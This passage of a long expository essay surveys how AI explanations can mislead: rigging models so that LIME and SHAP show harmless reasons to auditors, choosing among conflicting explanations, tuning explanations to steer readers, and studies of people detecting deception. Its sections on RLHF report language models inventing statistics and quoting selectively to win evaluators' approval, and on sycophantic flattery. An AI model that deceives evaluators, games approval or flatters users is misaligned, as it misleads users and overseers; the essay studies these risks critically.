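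HealthDay's *Emotions May Sidetrack Use of Safety Devices* (2011) describes one of the tasks, a choice between two cars with different airbags. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers in a serious crash have a 2 percent chance of dying with the weaker airbag. With the stronger one they have a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself kills them. A driver who avoids the stronger airbag because it might kill them nearly doubles their overall risk of death.

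Providers offer explanations partly as a safeguard, because an explanation should help the customer spot a bad recommendation before paying for it. When the app's owner uses the explanation to hide the commission, the safeguard itself causes the harm. The comparison with the drivers is limited, however, because they weigh known risks in advance, whereas the customer finds out afterwards. A customer who takes explanations for sales talk also does not see them as protection.

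*Safety First?* also identifies conditions that weaken betrayal aversion, including when the betrayal is an omission instead of an action. If this applies to explanations, an explanation that leaves out the commission would upset customers less than one that falsely says Fund A has the lowest charges, although both conceal why Fund A came first.

A related experiment suggests that people dislike the risk of betrayal even when no safeguard is involved. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries two gambles with identical payoffs and probabilities. Another person decided the outcome of one, and chance decided the outcome of the other. People were less willing to take the gamble when a person decided. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* cautions that other motives, such as a general dislike of losses, may have contributed to results like this.

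### Rereading the message

Friestad and Wright offered another reason in 1994 with their persuasion knowledge model. In this model, people learn over their lives how salespeople, advertisers and others try to influence them, and use this knowledge to interpret what they hear. When they recognise something as a sales tactic, its meaning changes for them.

The line "seven in ten customers like you chose it" reads like a fact until the customer learns that the owner picked the line from twenty candidates because it led to the most sales. The customer may then wonder who counts as "like you", and whether the friendly tone and the short list of factors also came from sales tests. An error would not usually prompt these questions. A customer who learns about the old price list will check the prices, but has no reason to reconsider the tone.

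Recognising a motive does not always do much damage. People know that advertisements exist to sell things, yet they keep reading them and buying the products. The change of meaning matters most when people had taken the message for neutral information, as they often do with an explanation. People can also suspect a motive that isn't there. A customer who wrongly suspects an app will discount its honest explanations, so one company's manipulation may reduce trust in other companies that have done nothing wrong.

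### Losing the means of checking

All of these reasons would also apply to a dishonest accountant or shopkeeper, but another is specific to explanations. Most customers cannot inspect the ranking program, so the explanation is their main way of judging whether to accept a particular recommendation. When the app makes an error, an honest explanation may reveal it, for instance by citing a price the customer knows is out of date, whereas a manipulative explanation deprives the customer of the chance to notice it.

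To illustrate the size of this loss, again with invented numbers, suppose 70 percent of the app's recommendations are good. An honest explanation sounds convincing for 90 percent of the good recommendations but only 30 percent of the bad ones, because it tends to expose their weaknesses. A manipulative explanation sounds convincing for 90 percent of both. Let q be the chance that an explanation is manipulative.

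Before reading the explanation, the customer should put the odds that a recommendation is good at 70 to 30. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence. A convincing explanation multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing one when the recommendation is good, divided by the chance of seeing one when it is bad:

0.9 / (0.3(1 − q) + 0.9q)

| Chance of manipulation (q) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the recommendation is good | Bad recommendations that sound convincing, out of every 100 recommendations |
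|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 87.5% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 85% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 27 |

When every explanation is manipulative, a convincing one gives the customer no information, so the chance that the recommendation is good stays at 70 percent. A customer who buys whenever the explanation sounds convincing will accept three times as many bad recommendations as with honest explanations. They will not notice the difference at the time and will still believe that each recommendation has an 87.5 percent chance of being good.

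Suppose instead that an ordinary bug reduces the share of good recommendations from 70 to 50 percent but the explanations stay honest. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that a recommendation is good from 50 to 75 percent. A customer who buys only on convincing explanations is therefore better off with the faulty app and honest explanations, where 75 percent of purchases are good, than with the sound app and manipulative explanations, where 70 percent are.

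Discovering the manipulation also gives the customer reason to doubt past recommendations. A customer who has bought ten funds on convincing explanations would have expected one or two to be bad. If all the explanations were manipulative, the customer should now expect three bad funds, and the old explanations cannot help identify them. A bug can also cast doubt on old recommendations, but honest explanations would help the customer work out which ones it affected.

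The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that honest explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that people often do not consider explanations in detail, and customers who barely read an explanation were never using it as a check. The second is that the recommendations stay equally good. An owner who manipulates explanations may well manipulate recommendations too, as the savings app's owner did by adding points for commission. If the customer concludes that only half of the recommendations are good, a convincing but manipulative explanation does not raise the chance that a particular recommendation is good above 50 percent.

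### Can software betray anyone?

On Baier's account, only someone whose good will we depend on can betray us, and an app has no good will to depend on. Feeling betrayed by an app would then be a kind of mistake.

People might therefore care less about motives when they judge machines. According to Kox and colleagues, Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from a series of experiments that people mostly judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* similarly reports that participants' positive feelings fell more after a robot's failure of ability than after a human's, but more after a human's failure of integrity or benevolence than after a robot's. Kox and colleagues expected the same pattern but did not find it, possibly because both of their guides were figures on a screen with whom students could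 barely interact.

If people do judge machines by results, they may treat manipulation and error much alike, since both cost 1,900 euros. But the argument about checking applies even if the machine has no motives. Customers lose their means of checking whenever explanations sound equally convincing for good and bad funds, even if nobody intended to deceive them, as with the model trained only on sales.

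People can also blame the company rather than the software. Kox and colleagues hold that a machine's choices ultimately reflect its developers' intentions, and most people who read about the robot that secretly filmed a guest thought that someone other than the robot had also been deceptive. Baier's account then applies after all, because the customer was depending on the owner's good will. The assumption that dishonesty is a lasting trait also makes more sense for a company than for its software, which the company can retrain in a week.

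If customers blame the company, the loss of trust may spread. The accusation against the accountant concerned a single tax return, but an app's owner can show the same manipulative text to every customer and may use the same methods in its other products. The company might limit the damage by passing the manipulation off as a technical fault. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's instructions and then gave an explanation. Blaming outside factors repaired trust the most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it the least.

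### How much distrust is reasonable?

Giving up on an app after one manipulative explanation may be an overreaction. In the example above, a customer who learns that all the explanations are manipulative should ignore them, but 70 percent of the recommendations are still good. A customer who would pick a good fund only half the time without help should keep following the recommendations. They would then be relying on the app without trusting it, like Baier's shopper.

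Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *betrayal aversion is reasonable*, defend people who go further than this. They accept the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people often judge by moral rules of thumb, but disagree with him about cases that involve a risk of betrayal. A person might reasonably care about not being betrayed as well as the injury itself, just as many people would mind a burglary more than an accidental loss of the same amount. It is less clear that this concern justifies doubling one's risk of dying in a crash.

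How much a customer should change their opinion of the owner depends on what they thought before. With the invented figures used earlier, one deception multiplies the odds that the owner is dishonest by 100. A customer who had put the chance of dishonesty at 2 percent should now put it at about 67 percent, while one who had put it at 0.1 percent should raise it only to about 9 percent.

How far trust should fall also depends on what the customer has discovered. Language models sometimes give false explanations even when nobody is trying to deceive. If honest providers' systems did this in 5 percent of cases and dishonest providers' systems in 10 percent, one false explanation would only double the odds of dishonesty, and the first customer's estimate that the provider is dishonest would rise from 2 to about 4 percent. Total distrust would be an overreaction to that. It would be much easier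 to justify if the customer had seen the owner's sales tests, because honest providers rarely use such tests to choose their explanations.

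## How can an explanation be made to mislead?

The owner of the savings app could hide the commission by lying about why Fund A came first, but anyone who inspected the ranking program could expose the lie. Researchers have demonstrated subtler methods, several of which require no false statements. Training can also lead a system to give misleading explanations without anyone planning it.

### Harmless factors in place of the real ones

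Developers often explain a complex model by building a simple one that imitates it. They usually judge the simple model by its fidelity, the share of cases in which its output matches the original's. Fidelity is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

Suppose a cruder savings app recommends a fund if, and only if, it pays a commission. The app covers 1,000 funds. Half have managers who pick the investments, and half track a market index. Most of the managed funds pay a commission, and most of the index funds do not.

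| | Pays a commission, so the app recommends it | Pays none, so the app does not |
|---|---|---|
| Managed fund | 480 | 20 |
| Index fund | 20 | 480 |

The owner could explain the app with the rule "We recommend funds with a professional manager." This rule matches the app's verdict on 960 of the 1,000 funds, a fidelity of 96 percent, although the app never checks whether a fund has a manager. If all the managed funds paid a commission and none of the index funds did, fidelity would be 100 percent, but the rule would still be unfaithful to how the app decides. This would show only when something changed, for instance if a managed fund stopped paying commission and the app stopped recommending it.

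*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) uses two perfectly correlated factors to prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. In its framework, users want to see some factors in an explanation, object to others and are indifferent to the rest. An explanation is acceptable if it contains all the desired factors and none of the prohibited ones, and users trust a system if its explanation is acceptable and reaches some minimum fidelity. An explanation is misleading if it leads users to trust a system they would reject if they saw how it worked, or to reject one they would trust.

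A second proof covers imperfect correlations. It shows that some acceptable explanation disagrees with the system in at most L + 2R + A of cases. L is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the system. R is how often the system disagrees with the best substitute that uses only acceptable factors, and A is the fidelity lost by requiring the substitute's explanation to be acceptable too. If L is 2 percent, R is 1 percent and A is zero, the limit is 4 percent, so the explanation can mislead anyone who is satisfied with 96 percent fidelity. R is small when other factors carry the same information as the prohibited ones, as postcodes often do with race.

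Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested the idea on bail decisions, in which a judge must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. They surveyed 47 law students, who objected most to race and gender as factors and most wanted to see earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers built a model from court records that used race and gender but neither of the factors the students wanted. They also adapted an explanation algorithm to control which factors appeared in its explanations. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

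| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both prohibited and desired factors | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired factors only | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender made most of the difference, and the reasons the students gave support this. Warning the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not keep them from being misled. With only about ten students in each group, the gap between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between 10 and 70 percent is harder to attribute to chance.

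The experiment also shows a weakness in judging a system by its list of factors. The last explanation reproduced about 98 percent of the model's decisions without mentioning race or gender. If a court adopted that explanation as its actual rule, nearly all defendants would get the same decision as before. Yet most students would have accepted that rule after rejecting the original model.

### Deceiving the explanation method

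In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues called this kind of deception "fairwashing". According to Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, a company that fairwashes its model gives the false impression that the model is fair, which deprives people of the chance to contest unfair decisions. They say later work, including a 2021 study by Aïvodji and colleagues, showed how easy fairwashing is.

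A company can also rig the model itself. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built biased models for which two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, produced harmless-looking explanations. LIME explains an output by making many altered copies of the case, running the model on them and working out which alterations changed the result. These copies are often unrealistic, such as a fund with a famous manager and no charges. A rigged model can therefore discriminate in realistic cases but not in artificial ones, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. An analyst using the standard software would then produce a misleading explanation without knowing it.

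Goethals and colleagues describe attacks at other stages too. Baniecki and colleagues tampered with training data to distort charts of how a model's output varies with a single factor. Dombrowski and colleagues made almost invisible changes to images that did not change the model's output but drastically altered the map of which parts of the image had mattered. In a later study, Slack and colleagues found a way to offer certain groups an easier route to a favourable decision while the model appeared fair to auditors. These studies show that a provider could do such things, but they do not establish whether any company has.

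### Choosing among explanations that disagree

Several valid methods can give different explanations for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. A provider can then mislead by choosing the explanation that suits it, without tampering with anything. The methods disagree because a complex model usually has no single true reason for an output, so each method needs its own assumptions about how to divide the credit among the factors.

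SHAP, for example, compares a case with a set of reference cases, which somebody has to choose. When a score is a sum of points, like Fund A's, a factor's contribution is its points minus the average points for that factor in the reference set. The averages in this table are invented.

| Factor | Fund A's points | Average of all funds | Contribution | Average of funds that pay commission | Contribution |
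|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 30 | 20 | +10 | 20 | +10 |
| Five-year return | 22 | 20 | +2 | 15 | +7 |
| Commission | 20 | 5 | +15 | 20 | 0 |

The commission accounts for most of Fund A's high score when the fund is compared with all funds, but for none of it when the fund is compared only with others that pay commission. The owner could defend the second comparison by saying that customers should compare like with like, and every figure in it would be correct.

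Counterfactual explanations can vary even more. Goethals and colleagues took one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset and compared the results of ten counterfactual algorithms. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, a third changed all 14 entries, and a fourth found no explanation. A provider could include any factor in this applicant's explanation by switching algorithms.

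Switching methods from one customer to the next might attract attention, since some methods produce charts and others produce sentences. Changing a method's settings is less noticeable. DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals for the same decision, lets the provider choose which factors can appear in them, so a bank can hide discrimination by gender by leaving gender out. Some other programs produce explanations that vary randomly between runs, so a provider can rerun them until it gets a convenient one.

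Choosing an explanation to mislead would be hard to tell apart from normal practice. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. Having several explanations can also be useful. Developers debugging their own model can learn from each one, and a rejected borrower who received them all could look for the easiest route to approval. The danger arises when the provider and the reader have opposing interests and the provider shows only one explanation.

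A provider can use explanations to discriminate even when the model does not. Goethals and colleagues imagine a company that tells the applicants it favours to make an easy change, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to make a nearly impossible one, such as hugely increasing their income. All the advice could be correct, and someone testing the model's decisions would find nothing wrong, but only the favoured applicants could act on the advice.

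### Explanations fitted to the reader

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, designed explanations around how readers react to them. They first collected decisions from 272 people online. Each person judged 15 cases with the help of an AI recommendation and scores showing how much each factor or word had contributed to it. Depending on the task, they decided whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

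The researchers used these records to train a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They also gave the network the product of each factor's value and its score, to capture how a high score draws attention to a factor. The network predicted 65 to 79 percent of decisions correctly, depending on the task, which is modest because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no decisions right.

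Li and Yin then chose the decision they wanted people to make in each case and searched for the explanation most likely to lead to it. The search began with random scores and adjusted them step by step, each time using the network to predict how a reader would respond. The only restriction was that the scores had to add up to support for the AI's actual recommendation, so the individual scores did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it. The search did not need access to the AI model, so an intruder with records of past decisions could carry it out.

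To test whether this worked, the researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the reoffending task, for example, they steered people toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Of the new participants they recruited, 310 saw manipulated scores and the rest saw ordinary SHAP or LIME scores. Everyone working on the same task saw recommendations from the same AI model.

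Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, and fair decisions would produce similar rates for Black and white defendants. Manipulated scores made decisions significantly more unfair in terms of false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and in terms of false negatives in the task about biased texts. The effect on false positives in the toxicity task fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Three of the eight comparisons (four tasks with two measures each) showed clear effects, so the technique can shift decisions but does not do so reliably.

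Participants who saw manipulated explanations rated them about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as other participants rated the ordinary ones, and they trusted the AI about as much. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. The evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and the final survey asked for ratings but did not ask whether anything seemed suspicious.

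Li and Yin also used the same technique to improve people's decisions. They estimated the right answer in each case by combining the AI's prediction with human judgments, then fitted explanations that steered people toward that answer. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, in which people already got more than 80 percent right. These explanations were still manipulative. A hospital that used them might make better diagnoses, but its doctors would be misled about which factors the AI relied on.

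### Reasons written for a given answer

A language model can write fluent reasons for opposite answers to the same question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this ability to prepare an experiment for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had said the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sided with that person and gave reasons. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the same style to reach the opposite verdict, using arguments from a human reply.

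In another experiment, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat whatever a user had done as justified, and another to treat it as unjustified. Each version then discussed real conflicts from people's lives. The instructions set the verdict in advance, so the reasons the model gave could not have produced it. People nevertheless used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the approving version as for the disapproving one. Someone who sees only one version cannot tell that the model would have argued the other side if instructed to.

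*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes how models can argue for wrong answers. The models read a long article, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for their choice. They sometimes quoted only the passages that suited their answer, and sometimes made up evidence. One model wrongly argued that redirecting money toward open-access journals would bring publishers more funds. It supported this with invented statistics, which convinced a human evaluator.

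Other arguments were internally consistent but subtly confused cause and effect. Cruder models' arguments had been easier to catch because they defended one answer at the start and the other at the end. The assistant in the savings app could also make a consistent but misleading case for Fund A, for example by citing only the years in which the fund did well. Other researchers have since criticised the training that Wen and colleagues used, but these examples still illustrate how persuasive prose can support a wrong answer.

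### Training that rewards what convinces

Wen and colleagues trained those models, without any instruction to mislead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models more helpful. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people are likely to approve, which may not be the correct answers the developer wants.

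Suppose a model gets 60 percent of questions right, and hurried evaluators approve 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 70 percent. The model could raise this to 82 percent by getting 84 percent of questions right. It could also reach 82 percent without becoming more accurate, if its arguments became persuasive enough for evaluators to approve 70 percent of its wrong answers. Training that counts only approval rewards both changes equally.

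Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in small models. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer about an article, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but the evaluators approved their work more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
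|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The third reward was based on test results instead of human ratings. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest ones. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

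These figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Rewarding approval still gives a model an incentive to persuade, but the table is poor evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

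Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, offers better evidence that people reward misleading reasons. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the disputes.

In the experiment with real conflicts, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with either the approving or the disapproving version of GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, those who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher for quality, trusted its integrity 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The approving version was less likely to discuss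 the other person's point of view, so its reasons may have misled people partly by omission.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title, adding an experiment in which some people believed that a human had written the replies. People thought less of a reply if they believed it came from an AI, but flattery influenced them just as much. Knowing that the adviser is a machine therefore offers little protection against flattery.

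These experiments probably exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because they compared the flattering version with a disapproving one that had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some people may have preferred the flattering version because the other one criticised them unfairly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral version, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

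The experiments also changed the models' behaviour through instructions rather than training. Cheng and colleagues believe that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. This fits what users preferred, but the experiments do not show how much of the flattery comes from that training.

### Who gains?

A developer can profit from flattery without having planned it, because users come back. Goethals and colleagues list reasons why other providers might mislead on purpose: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. A manufacturer of self-driving cars could choose an explanation that blames a crash on human error. A political group could explain a model of how well immigrants integrate by stressing language skills and leaving out government support. Providers' motives can also conflict. For the same patient, a hospital may gain from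 an explanation that favours an expensive treatment, and an insurer from one that favours a cheap treatment.

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) examines the financial motive through a hypothetical market in which companies sell advertising space beside their explanations. In one example, an algorithm rejects a job applicant called Sally. She could have got an interview if she had known the programming language Python or had an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would take far less time and money, but if business schools pay more for advertisements, the employer has a reason to tell her about the MBA.

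Greene and colleagues also simulated a lender that sells advertising space beside its explanations. They used a German credit dataset and scaled the results up to 75.5 million American credit card applications a year. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for space beside explanations that mention certain factors, such as housing or employment.

| What the lender does | Advertising revenue a year | Increase |
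|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate explanations | $4.5 million | |
| Favours explanations with high-priced factors | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Adds an unnecessary high-priced factor | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Rejects more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Rejects more applicants and adds a factor | $45.1 million | 907% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed price difference, and the simulation leaves out the income the lender loses by making fewer loans. Even the most profitable strategy brings in only about 60 cents per application, so few lenders would turn away good borrowers for it. They are more likely to be tempted to add a factor to an explanation, which costs them almost nothing. The owner of the savings app has a stronger motive than any of these lenders, because the misleading explanation sells the product itself.

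Advertising could also benefit the people who receive explanations. Greene and colleagues note that companies rarely explain automated decisions to consumers, and advertising revenue would give them a reason to start. If the employer did tell Sally about Python, an advertisement for a Python course might be what she needed.

Greene and colleagues expect reputation to set some limit on abuse, because a company that keeps giving people poor explanations will eventually lose their trust. This works only if people recognise that the explanations are poor. Participants rated Li and Yin's manipulated explanations no worse than ordinary ones, and they rated flattering advice higher than disapproving advice. A company that judged its explanations by customer ratings would have no reason to change them.

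## Do people notice a misleading explanation?

People tend to notice a misleading explanation when they already know enough to doubt the answer it supports, and rarely notice one otherwise. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer, then record whether people accept the answer or how much they trust it. But people can reject a wrong answer because they know the right one, without finding fault with the explanation, or notice that the explanation is misleading and accept the answer anyway. Only a few studies recorded what participants thought of the explanations.

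### Reasons for false headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 judgments from 1,192 people in the United States. Each person saw 20 statements, either all news headlines or all trivia, and rated them from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could revise their rating.

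Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Comparing the two groups let the researchers separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict alone. To produce the reasons, they had GPT-3 complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each statement, then selected the most coherent results.

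| Change in belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Added by a misleading explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Total | +1.03 | −2.44 |

The explanations made the effect worse, but the wrong verdict alone accounted for about 70 percent of the total. For trivia, explanations added nothing measurable, possibly because wrong verdicts alone had already shifted beliefs by 1.19 points for false statements and 2.57 for true ones, which may have left little room for a further shift. The trivia results also need some caution because the paper's own example has the labels reversed. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that black boxes are orange, as deceptive.

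*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the version published a year later, covers only the 589 people who judged headlines. Its title refers to a comparison with honest explanations, in which misleading explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones.

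The misleading explanations were not necessarily better arguments, because an honest explanation often tells people what they already believe, which leaves little room for change. Someone who rates a true headline 4.5 can go up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but can come down by 3.5 after a misleading one. The researchers also had not registered this comparison before the experiment, unlike their main analysis.

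Participants sometimes reacted to bad logic. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Many of GPT-3's explanations failed this test. One used a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election to support a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce. Invalid explanations of false headlines left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, roughly enough to cancel the belief that explanations added on average. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

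Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to reason logically could protect them from misleading explanations. This would help them reject irrelevant reasons, but an invented fact can still logically support a verdict. For example, the AI dismissed a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland by stating that he had never done so. The logic is sound, so only someone who knows or looks up the facts can tell that the explanation is false.

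### Wrong answers that sound expert

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied a wider range of subjects. They took questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, write short explanations for right and wrong answers. They recruited 205 people at an American university and on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person rated their trust in 40 answers, 10 correct and 30 wrong, on a seven-point scale.

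The researchers define a trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a style of explanation s:

gap(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the correct answer with an ordinary explanation

If people rate their trust in a wrong answer at 4.5 and in the correct one at 5.5, the gap is −1. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more. The gap shows how well people tell the answers apart, but not how much they trust the AI overall. For example, someone who rates every answer 2 has the same gap of zero as someone who rates every answer 7.

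Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was nearly identical for wrong answers (4.53) and correct ones (4.59). These figures cover only the ratings that participants attributed to the persuasiveness of the explanation, about 65 percent of the total.

| Participants' reason for their rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation was persuasive | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
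| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| All reasons combined | | | −0.37 |

The first row understates how perceptive people were, because a participant who recognises a wrong answer will probably credit their own knowledge and so is left out of that row. The combined gap of −0.37 is a fairer summary, though still small on a seven-point scale. The experiment also had no wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the misplaced trust came from the explanations.

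The averages hide large differences between questions.

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

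People trusted wrong answers more than correct ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations are more dangerous in subjects that depend on facts than in those that depend on reasoning. But history also depends on facts, and people were especially good at rejecting wrong answers about history and politics. Participants may simply have known more about history than about medicine.

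The study also varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and format of the explanations. The most persuasive ones usually cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals did worse in most subjects. This fits the idea that people notice manipulation more easily when it does not look like expert advice. The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable, because each of the 126 possible combinations received only about 49 ratings for wrong answers, and chance probably helped some of them to the top.

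Fan and colleagues also report that trust falls as people detect more attacks, but they counted any trust rating of 1 to 3 as a detection, without asking participants whether they had detected anything. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one such rating and close to 2 after ten in a row. Someone who has just given ten low ratings probably tends to rate low and will do so again, so this finding is partly circular. A better measure is the trend across all participants, whose ratings fell by an average of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session.

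### How much an explanation adds

Researchers can isolate the effect of a misleading explanation by comparing it with no explanation. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, with 162 people and a system that worked at random. Participants looked at a table of figures and predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw the prediction of the supposedly intelligent system, called SAL3, and could keep or change their own.

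SAL3's predictions were right exactly half the time. It also gave some participants reasons, such as that 86 percent of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The percentage came from real records but had played no part in the prediction. When the system disagreed with a participant, an explanation roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer. Someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch 69 percent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no effect to more than four times the odds.

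Participants who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to say they trusted the system. But participants' confidence in their first answer affected whether they switched far more than the explanation did. Those with no confidence switched about 71 percent of the time without an explanation and 87 percent with one, while confident participants switched 10 percent of the time without and 14 percent with. Sadeghi and colleagues chose tasks in which people could not easily check the answer. They argue that explanations have less effect when people can see whether a system is right, as they can with the solution to a maze.

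*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which fifty participants chose between routes on a map, each marked with its travel time. A navigation agent then recommended a route that served its own purposes, and participants, who could check the recommendation against the travel times, chose again. The researchers had in mind a shopkeeper who pays for recommendations that send drivers past the shop.

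| How the agent presented its recommendation | How often people switched to it |
|---|---|
| A long, truthful text about traffic lights, terrain and similar matters | Over 43% |
| A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Flattery of the driver's taste | 18% |
| Formulas for speed and distance | 15% |
| A table of routes by speed, with no explicit explanation | 10.7% |

Of the 50 participants, 44 (88 percent) changed their minds at least once. That figure overstates how persuasive the agents were, because each participant had several chances to switch, and even the most successful agents failed more than half the time. The comparison with the plain table is more informative and suggests that the explanations made people about four times as likely to switch, although the table also differed from the other agents in layout and tone.

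People switched even though they could see the travel times. Some may have assumed that the agent knew about hills or traffic, so its explanation gave them a reason to discount those times. Masters and colleagues did not ask whether participants had noticed anything suspicious. At the end, though, 88 percent chose to have one of the agents in their car, and nearly all of them picked one of the two that had misled people most often.

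### Accurate details that hide the reason

The long text about traffic lights and terrain misled people without containing a false statement. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but irrelevant detail could also hide discrimination. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

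Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in front of them. Besides the predictions, one group saw only the candidate's profile and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus three similar candidates from the past and charts of the current candidate's scores. This group saw the past candidates' real exam results, which hid that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

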